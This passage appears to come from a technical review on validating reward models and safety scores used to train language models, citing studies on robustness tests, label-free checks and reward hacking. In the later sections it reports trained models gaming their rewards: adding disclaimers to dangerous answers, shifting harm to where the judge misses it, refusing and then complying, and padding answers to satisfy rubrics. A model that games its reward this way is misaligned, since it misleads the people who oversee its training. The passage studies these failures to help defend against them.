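Irrelevant edits are much easier to produce in bulk than relevant ones, and most published tests use them. Lee and colleagues appended opinions, appeals to authority and claims of safety to harmful responses, and Jev's verdict rarely changed. But a judge that gave every response the same score would also pass this test. The language models that judged scientific claims had a milder form of this fault, since they missed most of the relevant edits. A developer therefore needs to test with both relevant and irrelevant edits.

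*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of irrelevant changes. The researchers altered RM-Bench examples in ten ways. Five changed the prompt, for example by adding typos or a random web link, and five changed the responses, for example by substituting synonyms, expanding the text or translating it. They then measured the reward model's confidence in the better response, defined as the Bradley–Terry probability implied by the score difference.

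A drop in the reward model's confidence can show a problem before its accuracy falls. In the first lithium example, scores of 2.0 and 0.5 gave a confidence of 82%. If the scores are 1.6 and 0.9 after translation into Spanish, the reward model still picks the right response, but its confidence falls to 67%.

Reward Auditor uses a permutation test to decide whether such losses are systematic. If a change had no systematic effect, each example's confidence would be as likely to rise as to fall. The program therefore repeatedly flips the signs of the observed differences in confidence at random and counts how often the result is at least as bad as the real one. It also reports the size of the effect, because a tiny loss can be statistically significant in a large test set, and it corrects for running ten tests at once.

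Of 26 reward models, 21 couldn't stay reliable under both kinds of change on the chat examples. Synonyms and translation did the most damage. Performance was fairly stable on mathematics and code but fragile on both parts of the safety test. High accuracy on a clean test set evidently doesn't guarantee a stable score. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest average in Malik and colleagues' table of leading reward models, lost significant confidence on chat examples after both synonyms and translation. The older Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scored almost nine points lower on RewardBench 2 but had no significant loss on any of the ten changes.

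These tests are useful whether safety is modeled as reflective or formative, but they can't detect a kind of harm that the reward model fails to penalize. For example, a reward model that didn't penalize privacy violations in either English or Spanish would look stable across the two languages.

### Validation without labels

Developers sometimes need to compare language models in a language or sector that has no labeled responses. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) proposes three checks on a safety score for this situation and tries them on a Norwegian test with eight scenarios. In the test, one language model questioned the model being tested and another graded the conversation.

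The first check is whether the score separates models known to differ. The researchers compared ordinary language models with copies whose refusal direction had been removed. With capable models as questioner and grader, a randomly chosen run of the ordinary model scored higher than a randomly chosen run of the altered model at least 89% of the time. The second check is whether differences in scores come mainly from the models under test. The partial η², a measure of how much variation a factor accounts for after allowing for the others, was 0.52 for the tested model, 0.28 for the questioner and 0.25 for the grader. The third check is whether results are repeatable. For ordinary models, a single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points out of 100, while an average of nine runs differed from it by 0.9.

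To adapt the first check, a developer could have the reward model score responses from both versions of a language model. The check would still miss some failures, because removing the refusal direction mainly changes whether a model refuses. A reward model that only counted refusals would easily separate the two versions, but it would also give the highest score to an otherwise sound answer that disclosed Helen Marsh's diagnosis. A fairer test of a composite would use several altered models, each made worse on one harm.

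Gautam and colleagues claim only that their checks show the score responds to the tested model's behaviour rather than to noise. They do not claim to have established construct validity, and they leave it to the people deploying the model to show that the scenarios and grading match what safety means in their setting.

They also report how often a model fails critically, because an average score can hide these failures. Each scenario gets a severity score from 0 (critical failure) to 4 (no problem). A model with seven 4s and one 0 gets 87.5 out of 100, and so does a model with four 4s and four 3s, but only the first has a critical failure. When they compared two models for use in the Norwegian public sector, the safer one depended on the scenario category and the risk measure. They advise against reducing such results to a single ranking.

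### From benchmark accuracy to the trained model

Reward models are used to train language models, so the most relevant outside outcome is how safe the trained language model becomes. Early evidence suggested that reward model benchmarks were poor predictors of even general quality. *RM-Bench* reports a correlation of 0.21, indistinguishable from zero, between reward models' scores on the original RewardBench and the performance of the language models trained with them. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation among the top reward models.

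RewardBench 2 did better at predicting how well reward models select among responses. Malik and colleagues had a language model write 16 responses to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Across 113 reward models, average RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with performance on seven tests. The tests covered mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning, following instructions and general chat, but not safety.

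The relationship was much weaker for reinforcement learning. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models. Some high-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different family of language models than the one being trained. *R-Align* (2026) describes two reward models with similar benchmark accuracy. The reward rose steadily during training with both, but one language model kept improving while the other's performance collapsed.

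Accuracy counts all ranking mistakes equally, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that some don't hurt training and a few even help. It proposes a "harm-aware" accuracy, where "harm" means damage to the training process rather than to people. This measure usually predicted the trained model's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly.

Evidence about safety itself is scarcer. *CleanRM* (2026) trained reward models on PKU-SafeRLHF with several methods for correcting noisy labels, then used them to train two language models. Every correction method led to higher safety scores than no correction. With CleanRM's own method, one language model's score on the FFT safety test rose by 79.5%, from 0.287 to about 0.52. So better labels can make the trained model safer, but this comparison doesn't show whether a benchmark would have predicted the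 size of the improvement.

Lee and colleagues provide a clearer reason for caution. They trained the same language model with two rewards from the same judge, Jev. One reward was Jev's probability that a response was harmless, and the other was 1 if that probability was above 50% and 0 otherwise. The two rewards classify every response identically at that threshold, so they have the same accuracy on any set of safe/unsafe labels. But they had different effects in training, which accuracy alone could not have predicted.

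### Validity under training

A test usually measures responses that nobody wrote in order to pass it, but during training the language model changes in whatever way raises the reward. If safety is a trait, this can break the connection between the trait and its indicators. For example, a language model may learn to add disclaimers to dangerous answers, which raises the reward without making the answers safer.

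The components of a formative composite are harder to fake than reflective indicators. If a language model stops disclosing diagnoses only because disclosures lower its reward, its responses still disclose fewer diagnoses. But training on the composite does not discourage harms that the composite omits. Suppose three listed harms each fall from 10% to 2% of responses, while an unlisted harm rises from 5% to 30%. The average number of listed harms per response falls from 0.30 to 0.06, but the average including the unlisted harm rises from 0.35 to 0.36. A composite that adds up its components also lets a language model offset a harm by doing well on another component.

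#### Experiments with a single score

Lee and colleagues looked for harm that had moved to where Jev couldn't detect it. They called a response a confident miss if Jev passed it with at least 93% confidence but a second judge, which played no part in the reward, rated it harmful. They tracked both the number of confident misses and their share of all harmful responses, because the two can move in opposite directions. If harmful responses fall from 100 to 20 and confident misses from 10 to 5, the share rises from 10% to 25% even though there is less undetected harm.

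Something like this happened when the reward was Jev's probability. Confident misses became less frequent in all 11 training runs, and significantly in seven. In the main run they fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts. Their share of the remaining harm rose in most comparisons, because training removed the harm Jev could detect faster than the harm it missed.

With the yes/no reward, confident misses increased by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. Successful attacks on HarmBench fell from 28.7% to about 16%, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have approved the reward. The increase in confident misses was concentrated in medical and mental-health prompts, where it was 5.2 and 6.7 points, compared with a little over 1 point elsewhere. Reporting results separately for each harm can reveal this kind of gap. However, the researchers found it only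 by splitting the data afterwards, and a third judge's scores showed no significant change on those prompts.

A different failure appeared when WildGuard, an open guard model, supplied the reward. In one of two runs, confident misses roughly doubled, to 2.01%, according to one outside judge. Most of the additional misses began with a refusal and then provided what the user had asked for. An opening refusal usually indicates a safe response, but these responses were unsafe despite it. The other outside judge missed most of these cases, which is a good reason to use more than one judge.

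Human annotators should check the judges too. Two annotators reviewed 200 responses from two of the runs with the probability reward. Of the responses that Jev confidently passed but the main outside judge flagged, only 13.3% had a final human label of "harmful", so the outside judges had greatly overstated the number of confident misses. However, the annotators often disagreed, and the audit did not cover the runs with the yes/no reward, so the size of the increase in those runs is uncertain. The audit also found ten harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. Two frontier language models each caught only one of them, so sending such cases to a stronger judge would not have solved the problem.

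#### Experiments with rubrics

For rubric-based rewards, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses the common formula

R = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k,

where s_k is 1 if a judge thinks the response meets criterion k and 0 if not, and w_k is the criterion's weight. This is a composite, and a language model can exploit it in two ways. It can persuade the judge that it has met a criterion when it hasn't, or it can really meet the criteria while getting worse in ways that the rubric doesn't cover.

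The first is a measurement error in a component. *Rubric Dropout* measures it by having a stronger judge from another model family grade the same responses and counting the criteria that only the training judge accepts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) study it in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by giving the judge known biases. Because they know which biases the language model can exploit, they can see when it starts exploiting them and test whether a monitoring agent notices.

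A better judge doesn't fix a rubric that gives too little weight to some faults. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model's responses after training beat its earlier ones when strong judges applied the rubric, but lost when similar judges compared them without it. The rubric rewarded complete coverage more directly than it penalised wordiness, factual errors and irrelevant material.

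*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports work by Mahmoud and colleagues in which the rubric judge preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. Criteria that required a response to include something carried 90.2% of the rubric's weight. The trained version met 42.5% of these, up from 27.6%, but did worse on criteria that required it to avoid something. Longer answers with many claims gained more on the inclusion criteria than they lost on the avoidance criteria.

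This is a bad design for safety, which depends largely on what a response leaves out. In the earlier rubric for the lithium question, points for useful content similarly outweighed the deduction for disclosing personal information. Even the safety criteria can reward the wrong thing. In the case from Mahmoud and colleagues, 8.4% of the weight was for safety statements, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, and a language model could meet those criteria with a standard disclaimer.

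*RubricArmor* (2026) tries to fix faults in the rubric before training. Rubric Dropout works during training, leaving out a random selection of criteria at each step so that the language model doesn't keep optimising for the same rubric. If safety is a composite, though, a step that omits the privacy criterion doesn't penalise disclosures of private information. Other steps still apply the penalty, but it seems wise to exempt criteria for serious harms from random omission.

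Neither repair can guarantee that the list of harms is complete, but a developer can estimate the danger of omitting a harm by leaving out a known one on purpose. In a small trial run, the reward could cover harmful advice and violence but not privacy, while annotators still counted disclosures of private information. If disclosures stayed rare, training against the listed harms would seem to give some protection against the others. If disclosures became more common as the reward rose, the developer would have reason to expect the same of harms that nobody has listed yet.
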